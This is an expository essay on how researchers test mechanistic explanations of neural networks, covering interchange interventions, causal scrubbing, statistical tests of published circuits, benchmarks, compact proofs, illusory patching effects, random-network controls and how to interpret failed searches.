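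Ablation covers only the first half of Craver's test. Some parts of a network produce a steady signal that later parts rely on. Setting that signal to zero harms performance even if the signal has nothing to do with the task, which is one reason why Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages. The second half of the test helps to exclude such parts. If a head detects repeated names, its activity should change when the sentence contains no repeated name.

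Backup parts can make a real component fail the first half of Craver's test. The name movers normally do the copying, but removing them barely changes the output because other heads take over. Wang and colleagues had identified the name movers by altering only what each head sent directly to the output, so that other heads could not react. The test therefore works best when the researcher can change one part and hold the rest fixed, which is much easier in a network than in an animal.

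For Kästner and Crook, a mechanism consists of parts, their activities and their organisation. A circuit diagram shows the parts and some of the organisation. The explanation of what each part does could be wrong even if the circuit is perfectly faithful, so testing that explanation requires a different kind of experiment.

### Swapping a partial sum

Causal abstraction is a formal relation in which interventions on an algorithm's variables match interventions on the corresponding network states. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the partial sum somewhere, and then adds z. The test goes like this:

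1. Run the network on 1, 2, 3. The answer is 6, and the partial sum should be 3.
2. Run it on 4, 5, 6, where the partial sum should be 9, and record the activations at the place that is supposed to hold it.
3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but insert the recorded activations at that place.
4. Compare the result with the algorithm's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

This is called an interchange intervention. An answer of 12 would support the hypothesis. An answer of 6 would suggest that the network doesn't use that place, and 15 would suggest that the place already holds the full total.

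However, the swap would also give 12 if the network had stored y + z (1 + 11) or x + z (10 + 2) instead. A better second input is 4, 6, 9, for which the swap would give 13 if the network stored x + y, 16 if it stored y + z, and 15 if it stored x + z. One successful swap proves little, and the inputs have to be ones for which rival procedures give different results. Geiger and colleagues require a match for every pair of inputs. With three single-digit numbers, there are 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs.

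This test is stricter than training a second model, called a probe, to read the partial sum from the activations. A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, but a swap works only if the later steps use what was swapped.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) have since run almost exactly this experiment on a real network in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small further until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. They then used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions in activation space to swap, to look for each possible partial sum in each layer.

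Up to layer 4, the model held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the total. In between, x + y fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 works from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second. But no partial sum fitted perfectly. The model seemed to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

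A partial match is hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an account that passes 70 per cent of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. They address this by using different accounts for different inputs. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, some single accounts matched the model perfectly on no more than half, while a combination of two matched it on 75 per cent.

They also measure how specific a hypothesis is. The hypothesis that some set of activations determines the final answer passed every swap in every layer, but it doesn't describe the procedure. Combining accounts carries a similar risk, since splitting the inputs finely enough would produce a list of cases. A combination is more convincing if a simple rule determines which account applies to which inputs.

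*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that any algorithm can be written as a causal model, and that in practice researchers studying large models aim for an approximate match. Researchers must also choose which parts of the network to pair with which variables, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that they can miss a structure that exists if they test the wrong pairings.

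### Scrubbing away everything that shouldn't matter

An interchange intervention checks that a variable has the effect that a hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis also implies that many other things have no effect, and *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tests all of those claims together.

In its example, a network receives three numbers and decides whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C and the third number are irrelevant. Suppose the input is 5, 6, 7. If the hypothesis is right, a researcher can make these replacements without harming performance:

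- A's activation can come from the input 8, 0, 4, because 8 is also greater than 3.
- B's activation can come from 1, 9, 2, because 9 is greater than 3.
- C's activation can come from any input at all.

The algorithm works backwards from the output, making every replacement that the hypothesis allows and choosing the new inputs at random. It repeats this many times and compares the scrubbed network's average performance with the original's. If performance drops, the network was using some information that the hypothesis treated as irrelevant. Vague hypotheses pass more easily than detailed ones because they allow fewer replacements.

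Redwood Research prefers to replace a part's activations with those from other inputs, rather than with zeros or averages, because this keeps the network close to its normal state. The claim being tested is that the part carries no relevant information about the current input, and a random swap removes exactly that information.

Scrubbing checks only which inputs a part treats alike, not what the part represents. A part that signalled "3 or less" would group the inputs the same way as one that signalled "greater than 3", so either label would pass. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't eliminate every wrong hypothesis.

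Geiger et al. (2025) later described patching, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders all in terms of causal abstraction. On this view, the methods differ mainly in which interventions they use, so a researcher who reports that a mechanism passed should say which interventions they tried.

### Which published circuits pass statistical tests

A faithfulness score of 87 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how other circuits would score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) therefore applied formal statistical tests to six circuits to check whether each contained the right parts. Two of the circuits came from transformers compiled from known programs, and researchers had found the other four in trained models.

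Their three strictest tests work as follows:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to beat the full model as to lose to it. They allowed a chance of between 40 and 60 per cent.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score. If the two still rise and fall together, something relevant remains outside the circuit.
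- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing a useless one. To find out how much a useless connection matters, they added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

The two compiled circuits behaved as they should, which is some assurance that the tests are sensible. The other four did much worse.

| Circuit from a trained model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
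|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley") | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (predicting the next variable name in a program's documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name completion in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than in GPT-2 small (completing a span of years with a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only circuits from very small transformers passed any of the tests. In GPT-2 small, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the name circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, without making either circuit less faithful. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that every head in the name circuit mattered, because a head can matter even if some of its connections don't.

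The circuits still have some value despite these failures. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the model's connections. The equivalence test is also very strict in one way. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would never beat it, so it would fail as badly as one that always scored far below it.

Passing results also need some caution. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data show no clear departure from the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass. A test with too few prompts has little power to find flaws, so a circuit might pass only because the sample was too small.

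### Benchmarks with agreed tasks

When each research group chooses its own tasks and ablations, it is hard to tell whether a new method is better than an old one. The benchmark *MIB* fixes these choices. It uses four main tasks (name completion, two-digit arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions) and four language models, the largest being Llama-3.1 8B from 2024. It also keeps some test questions private so researchers can't tune their methods to them.

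One half of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. It measures the faithfulness of circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of a model's connections to all of them, and calculates how far the results are from a perfect score of 1. Random circuits had distances of about 0.7, while the best method overall, a version of attribution patching, had distances between 0 and 0.22. This method uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection, which takes far less compute than patching them one by one.

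Exact patching sometimes did worse than the methods that estimate its results. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit, then checked how often each method ranked a connection from the circuit above one from outside it. Attribution methods did so up to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for exact patching and 44 per cent for a random ranking. They suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow. Exact patching also measures each connection separately, so it can miss effects that appear only when several connections change together.

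The other half of the benchmark uses interchange interventions to look for particular variables. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that a model first finds the position of the right answer (say, fourth) and then looks up the letter there. In the best layers, swapping the position produced the predicted letter 96 per cent of the time in Gemma-2 2B and 93 per cent in Llama-3.1 8B. This is good evidence for one step of a recognisable procedure in models that nobody trained specifically for the task.

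In arithmetic, however, no method found a convincing carry variable. In column addition, 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1 and 30 + 47 does not, so if a model uses a carry variable, inserting the second sum's carry into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The results for Gemma were at chance, and the best result for Llama was 66 per cent. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a form that these methods can't detect. The first possibility would fit the evidence that Llama-3.1-8B adds by combining angles on circles, which doesn't require carrying.

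In the benchmark, distributed alignment search was the best method for finding variables. This is unsurprising, since it is the only method that learns its features from the hypothesis under test, which also gives it more opportunity to find a false match. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the individual numbers in a model's activations. But the benchmark tests only for variables that researchers already have in mind, so autoencoders may still help researchers discover unfamiliar ones.

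### Compact proofs

Interchange interventions and scrubbing test only a sample of inputs, so an explanation could pass and still be wrong about the rest. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which is whether an explanation helps to produce a compact proof about the network's performance across all inputs. A compact proof is a short, computer-checkable argument that a network's accuracy is at least some stated figure.

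Running a small network on every input proves its accuracy, even if nobody understands the network. For addition modulo 113, that takes 12,769 runs. But a model that reads ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, which requires facts about how the network works.

The proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose the understood part of a network always puts the right answer 5 points ahead. If researchers can show that the rest reduces that lead by at most 3 points, the network is always right. If they can only show that it reduces the lead by at most 8, the proof guarantees nothing, even if the real reduction is always tiny. Researchers can therefore judge an explanation by how short a proof it allows and how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true accuracy.

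In the dispute over group multiplication, Wu and colleagues' unified account led to useful guarantees and the coset account alone did not, although both described patterns that were present in the weights. A test that only looked for those patterns would not have distinguished the two accounts.

Compact proofs are hard to extend to large models because the allowance for unexplained behaviour in one layer feeds into the next and grows. The Alignment Research Center's mechanistic estimates and surprise accounting avoid some of this difficulty by giving up the guarantee. A proof may also fail only because nobody has found a tight enough bound. And a proof that a network is at least 95 per cent accurate does not explain the network's errors.

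### How much must an explanation cover?

None of these tests has an obvious pass mark. In a 2023 dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris, Neel Nanda and Oliver Habryka discussed where to set it. They measured an explanation by replacing part of a model with what the explanation says that part does, then checking how much of the part's contribution to performance remained.

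Greenblatt thought that an explanation of a large model needs to cover about 99 per cent of the model's improvement over guessing, because small differences in loss separate models with very different abilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that guessing common words gives a loss of 7, a weak model has a loss of 2.1 and a strong one has 2.0. An explanation that covers 98 per cent of the strong model's improvement over guessing leaves a loss of 2.1, the same as the weak model's. It might therefore explain grammar and common facts but miss everything that makes the strong model more capable and possibly more dangerous.

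Nanda found this point compelling but was not convinced that the standard had to be so high. He suspected that a stronger model does much better in a few crucial places rather than slightly better everywhere, so researchers could concentrate on those places. He also thought that some of the missing performance comes from clumsy ablations, which push a model into states it does not normally reach. One sceptic replied that the simpler reason for lost performance is that the explanation is wrong in some important way.

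By Greenblatt's standard, the best results at the time fell well short. Nanda's favourite example was a head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating earlier words when it shouldn't. A loose description of what the head does accounted for 77 per cent of its effect, and a more specific one for 30 to 40 per cent. For heads that complete repeated sequences, the participants estimated that the textbook description would recover only 10 to 20 per cent.

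How strict the test should be depends on the claim. Well-chosen swaps can show that a model uses a certain procedure on certain prompts, even if much of the model remains unexplained. For the claim that a model contains nothing dangerous, the 99 per cent standard seems too low, because the danger could lie in the last 1 per cent. The four agreed that, whatever the percentage, a small set of important components isn't an explanation until someone says what the components do.

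The sceptics also wanted explanations to be useful for something, and to beat simpler methods at it. Wang and colleagues had tried a version of this. Since their circuit relies on spotting repeated names, they added a sentence that repeated the other name too, such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives the milk away. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from less than 1 per cent. Repeating "John" instead didn't have this effect, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. But they admitted that someone could have found the trick without knowing about the circuit.

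In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) compared interpretability tools with simpler methods. They collected unexpected behaviour by language models, edited the prompts to find out what had caused it, and asked AI agents to predict the results of the edits. Agents with interpretability tools that read a model's activations predicted no better than agents that read only the transcript.

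## How an explanation can pass the tests without being the mechanism

An explanation can score perfectly on faithfulness or interchange interventions and still misdescribe the network. Explanations that contradict it may score just as well, or the method may be so flexible that it would find a match in almost any network. Researchers have demonstrated these problems mostly on networks small or simple enough to check, and on some that had learned nothing.

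### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit in it.

More than one algorithm can compute XOR. One program could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another could check for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and answer 1 if it finds either. The two procedures have different intermediate steps, so a network that follows one is not following the other.

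Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations, requiring each neuron's interpretation to be consistent with those of the neurons feeding into it. They found about 536 valid explanations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in all.

Two different readings can both describe a neuron's activity correctly. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs, A and B, outputs 0, 1 or 2. If a researcher counts any output above 0.5 as "yes", the neuron computes "A or B". If the cut-off is 1.5, it computes "A and B".

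Méloux and colleagues also started from the algorithm, taking the two procedures above and searching for neurons that could hold their intermediate variables. They found 159 matches in which every interchange intervention gave the predicted result. Both procedures had matches, so this approach did not single out one of them.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

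XOR allows unusually many explanations, because two binary inputs give only four cases to explain. A circuit that works alone also need not be the one the full network relies on, so a test of completeness would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits. That objection doesn't apply to the interchange interventions, a stricter test that two different algorithms still passed.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

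Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. If people want explanations to predict and control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

I find this comparison only partly reassuring. The two versions of mechanics give the same predictions for every experiment, while two explanations of a network may match only on the experiments already run. One might imply that removing a certain neuron will stop a behaviour, and the other that it won't. Removing the neuron would then be a useful test, and experiments of this kind helped sort out the conflicting accounts of how networks multiply group elements.

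In the XOR experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, that an explanation must account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on the statistics of the field, recommends more varied interventions. If several explanations still pass, it advises researchers to report all of them instead of only the one their method happened to return.

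### When the map does the computing

An interchange intervention needs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually require the map to be linear, so that each variable corresponds to certain directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't include this requirement, but without it passing the test means very little. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task.

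The proof makes four other assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No layer may lose information about the input, and every layer must have some activations that would produce each possible output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The adding network from earlier shows why this is enough. Suppose someone claims that one layer stores the sum of the first two numbers. Each input produces its own pattern of activations in that layer, so a map can label the pattern for 1, 2, 3 as "partial sum 3", whether or not the network has added anything yet. When the researcher swaps in a partial sum of 9, the answer should become 12. Some pattern in that layer makes the rest of the network output 12, and the map can translate the swap into that pattern, so the claim passes the test even though the map did the addition.

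An explanation can pass the tests even when the network cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on the name completion task. Their proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose one. They included untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task. In these models, 100 per cent of swaps gave the predicted name when the map was itself a neural network.

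Linear maps gave much more plausible results. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, and came close to perfect only once training was complete. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour linear maps, but they can't justify the preference formally. A linear map may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, while an unrestricted map will find variables that aren't there. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

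### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers had a very similar argument about what it means for a physical object to carry out a computation. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. A traffic light that goes from red to green to amber and back to red is one such machine. A rock is never in the same physical state twice, so someone could label its state at noon "red", its state a minute later "green", the next "amber" and the next "red". Under these labels, the rock has gone through the traffic light's cycle.

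David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a real implementation must also be one that would have behaved correctly in situations that didn't arise. If a technician had switched the light to amber at noon, it would have gone to red next, but Putnam's labels imply nothing about what the rock would have done. Interchange interventions test this by putting a variable into a state it would not otherwise have had.

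Chalmers also saw that this condition was too weak, because a rock with a suitable clock and dial could still meet it for any automaton that takes no input. He therefore proposed that the states of a computation should have parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the object. For example, a computer that stores two numbers must store them in two places.

Sutter and colleagues' proof shows that this requirement is also easy to get round. Their maps assign each variable its own set of coordinates, but only after mixing all the neurons in a layer together in any reversible way. If a researcher may choose any such mixing, requiring separate parts rules out very little.

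Several restrictions would give the test some content again:

- **Separate neurons for each variable.** This is close to what Chalmers wanted, but it would miss a variable that a network spreads over many neurons, as language models seem to do with the angles they use for addition.
- **Linear maps only.** *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks can store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but that there was no known example of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model.
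- **A limit on complexity.** Researchers could report how the score rises as the map gets more flexible. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much.
- **New inputs.** When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low.

I think the test on new inputs is the most useful of these, because it doesn't require knowing in advance how networks store information. But it isn't sufficient, since some of the flexible maps generalised to new inputs of the kind they had been trained on. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing restrictions case by case.

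### Patches that create the effect they measure

Linear maps can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that distributed alignment search can learn a direction that controls the output even though the model doesn't normally use it.

They illustrate this with a network of three hidden neurons that copies its input. For an input x, the neurons hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron isn't connected to the output. The second is connected but dormant, because it is always 0, so only the third passes the input to the output.

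Suppose the input is 1, so the three neurons hold 1, 0 and 1. A researcher patches in information from a run with the input 5, but only along the direction in which the first two neurons increase equally. This sets their sum to 5, as in the other run, and leaves their difference at 1. The neurons now hold 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch gives exactly the output of the other run without changing the third neuron, the only one that normally carries the signal. It transfers the difference between the inputs from the first neuron, which is disconnected from the output, to the second, which is normally dormant.

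Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the name completion task. They looked for a direction that carries the order of the names, both in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows what share of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

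| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, while patching one direction in it nearly halved the model's preference. Most of that effect vanished after removing the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output. At least three-quarters of the layer's dimensions can't affect its output, so many directions could produce this kind of illusion. In the residual stream, the learned direction kept most of its effect, and other experiments supported the idea that the model really uses it.

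The same illusion may explain why researchers could change a fact in a model by editing a layer that did not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. One of their arguments, as Méloux and colleagues summarise it, is that an explanation from distributed alignment search remains useful because it still lets people predict and manipulate the model. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that, in the three-neuron example, describing the same hidden layer with rotated axes would make the "illusory" direction the faithful one. They argue that rotating the axes is much less natural in GPT-2, where it would mix activations from different components.

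The reply defends the method well as a way to control a model. It doesn't help someone who wants to know where the model normally stores the order of the names, because the MLP result points to the wrong place.

### How common are inflated effects?

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared the effect of a learned direction with that of the whole state containing it, at 18,221 places in six small language models. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At one word in a film review, for instance, swapping the whole state moved the model's answer 9 per cent as far as replacing the entire review would, while swapping only the learned direction moved it 86 per cent as far.

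Part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole state if the rest has the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole state. If the whole state moves the answer by 1 unit and one direction moves it by 3, the rest must move it by −2. The usual training objective rewards a bigger effect, so it favours directions that leave out whatever has the opposite effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the search to match the effect of the whole state instead, most of the excess over that effect disappeared.

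Much of the excess also came from changes in attention. A learned direction can make later positions attend more to the patched word than they would with either original input. Holding the attention patterns fixed removed 58 per cent of the total excess.

Patching the whole state is therefore a useful check, and it requires no training. Several benchmarks, including *MIB*, already report it. If patching a learned direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole state, the extra effect is not good evidence about what the model normally does. By this standard, even the better direction in GPT-2 had a slightly inflated effect, at 140.7 per cent compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole state.

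The check can't distinguish an unused layer from one with two working parts that cancel each other out, because the whole state gives only the net effect. Makelov and colleagues consider this possibility for their MLP layer but think it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. They found statistically significant activity in parts of its brain because they had deliberately not corrected for testing many places at once. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests should produce about 50 false alarms.

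*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so the model had learned nothing about language. Even so, some of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because a random network still passes on information about its input. Reviews that contain "terrible" produce different activations from reviews that contain "great", and a probe can learn the difference without any training of the network.

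Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers scored the description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores, especially when the models were larger.

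The features themselves were less similar. One feature from an untrained model was active on the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes, so it tracked the word regardless of its meaning. A random network gives each word a consistent pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can easily find features of this kind, and they are easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues measured this range directly, and it distinguished trained from random models where the usual scores did not.

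Their result therefore shows that a high average score for descriptions isn't evidence that the features come from anything the model learned. Autoencoders may still find something real in trained models.

A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), put the randomness in the autoencoder instead of the model. It compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose features had to stay close to random directions. The restricted versions scored 0.87 against the ordinary ones' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

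These figures are a little less damning than they seem. The restricted features could move until their cosine similarity to the random starting direction fell to 0.8, an angle of about 37°. That leaves a lot of room to learn, because a feature at that angle has a component of 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions entirely, the autoencoders were noticeably worse at editing facts (0.57 to 0.62) and at reconstructing the activations.

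Their test on artificial data is more convincing, because they knew the true features in advance. They built activations from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

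The explanation may also not be unique. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that autoencoders with different random starting points can learn different features, and that most studies of circuits examine only one model.

### Choosing the right control

A network with random weights is the most obvious control, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several others. Randomising one block of layers tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned. Shuffling the labels tests whether the method would find a pattern in meaningless categories. A partly trained copy of the model can show whether the finding appears before the model can do the task.

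These controls need not take much computation. The chance of a real network outscoring all of 20 random ones by luck is 1 in 21, just under the usual 5 per cent threshold. Some controls, such as shuffled labels, don't require retraining the model.

Comparison with a random network is still a weak test of an explanation. A random network would fail at XOR, so nearly all of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found would pass this control, including the ones that contradict each other. The control can show that a finding depends on training, but not which of several explanations is right.

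### Testing the methods on a chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried their field's methods on a machine that people already understood completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record the state of every transistor at every moment, which is far more than anyone can record from a brain.

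They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. A little under half of the removals made no difference, and about the same number stopped all three games. Some transistors mattered only for Donkey Kong, but no transistor has anything to do with that game in particular. Each one is a tiny part of something general, such as a circuit that adds two bits, and a game can depend on a part that the other games don't use. A scientist who saw the same pattern in a brain might have wrongly concluded that these were the Donkey Kong cells.

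Other methods gave similar results. The activity of some transistors correlated strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although their function was not to process brightness. One statistical analysis did detect the chip's clock signal, but none of the methods revealed how the processor is organised into registers and an arithmetic unit, or the steps by which it carries out an instruction.

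Interpretability researchers have better tools than the ones Jonas and Kording tried. Someone who suspected that certain wires held a partial sum could check with an interchange intervention, but they would first have to think of partial sums. Someone who only removed parts and watched the games would probably never think of them.

A random control would not have revealed the mistake about Donkey Kong. A chip with scrambled wiring wouldn't run any games, and removing those transistors from the real chip does stop only one game from running. Jonas and Kording could tell that "Donkey Kong transistor" was the wrong description only because they knew how the chip worked.

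## What a negative result shows

Jonas and Kording's methods also failed to find the chip's registers, which were known to exist. If the chip had been a trained network, nobody could have said whether it lacked registers or the methods had missed them. Most negative results in interpretability are ambiguous in a similar way, and how much they prove depends on the kind of failure.

### Four kinds of negative result

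Suppose researchers search a language model for the carry digit of column addition, hoping to use it to predict the model's mistakes. They could be disappointed in four ways:

- The model has no carry variable, so there is nothing to find.
- The model has a carry variable, but the method can't detect it. It might lie along a curve in activation space, for example, when the method looks only for straight directions.
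- The model adds by another procedure that doesn't need a carry, such as combining angles on circles.
- The researchers find the carry, but it doesn't help them. They could predict the model's mistakes just as well by counting the digits in the sum.

It is often unclear which of these has happened. For example, Mueller and colleagues failed to find a carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B. The most likely explanation is that the model uses a different procedure, because there is separate evidence that it adds using angles.

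Finding the procedure that a network uses is more informative than a failed search for a different one, because it explains the failure. It still doesn't prove that the mechanism that the search was for is absent, since a network can contain two procedures for one task. It also guards against concluding that the network has no algorithm at all. Zhong and colleagues' networks with constant attention had no Clock, but they used another algorithm, the Pizza.

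If a method gives no practical gain, an engineer can reasonably stop using it, but the lack of gain is weak evidence about what the network contains.

### How far a failed search should change a belief

Bayes' theorem gives a rule for updating on a failed search:

new odds = old odds × (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate)

The odds are the probability that the mechanism exists divided by the probability that it doesn't. Power is the probability that the method detects the mechanism when it exists, and the false-positive rate is the probability that the method reports the mechanism when it doesn't exist. The fraction compares how often the search would find nothing in each case.

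Suppose that, before the search, the mechanism is as likely to exist as not, and that the false-positive rate is 10 per cent. If the power is 0.9, a failed search multiplies the odds that the mechanism exists by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and the probability falls from 50 to 10 per cent. If the power is 0.3, a failed search multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, and the probability falls only to about 44 per cent.

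| Power | Probability after a failed search, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 31% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 90% |

In the last row, the power equals the false-positive rate. The method is equally likely to fail whether or not the mechanism exists, so its failure is no evidence that the mechanism is absent.

When Nanda suggested that a failed search might be a "skill issue", he was in effect saying that the search had low power. That is a legitimate reply, but someone could check it. Without a figure for the power, an optimist who starts out 90 per cent confident can stay that confident after any number of failures.

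Several weak searches can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Ten failed searches, each with a power of 0.3, would reduce the probability that a mechanism exists from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent. But ten searches with the same method are rarely independent. If the mechanism is non-linear and every search uses a linear method, the tenth failure adds almost nothing to the first.

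Power also depends on which mechanism the search is for. A method might have a power of 0.9 for detecting the Clock and close to zero for detecting a procedure that nobody has thought of. A search for "some recognisable algorithm" therefore has no single power, and failing to find one is much harder to interpret than failing to find a carry.

### Measuring power with planted algorithms

Researchers can use random controls to estimate the false-positive rate. To measure power, they need networks that definitely contain the mechanism, and building such networks is the simplest way to get them.

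*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs do small tasks, such as sorting a list or checking that parentheses match. Because the compiler assigns each step to a part of the network, a researcher can run an interpretability method on the transformer and check the findings against the program. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) expanded the set to 121 programs. People had to write many of them because the best language models of the time often got them wrong.

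Compiled transformers don't look much like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero and none of their features overlap, so a method could do well on them and badly on anything else. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers to contain known circuits. They did this by building interchange interventions into the training:

1. Assign each step of the program to a part of the new network, and leave some parts with no role.
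2. Copy the activation of an assigned part from one input into a run on another. Penalise the network unless its output changes as the program predicts.
3. Do the same with a part that has no role, and penalise the network if its output changes at all.

The last step is essential because when Gupta and colleagues left it out, the network learned to do some of the computation in parts that were supposed to be idle. They included it when training their main models, and trained them until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out inputs.

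They then tested how well automatic methods could recover the circuits. One method, which removes connections whose ablation has little effect, clearly beat another that learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons had not shown a clear difference between the two, partly because they used circuits that people had found by hand, which might have been wrong.

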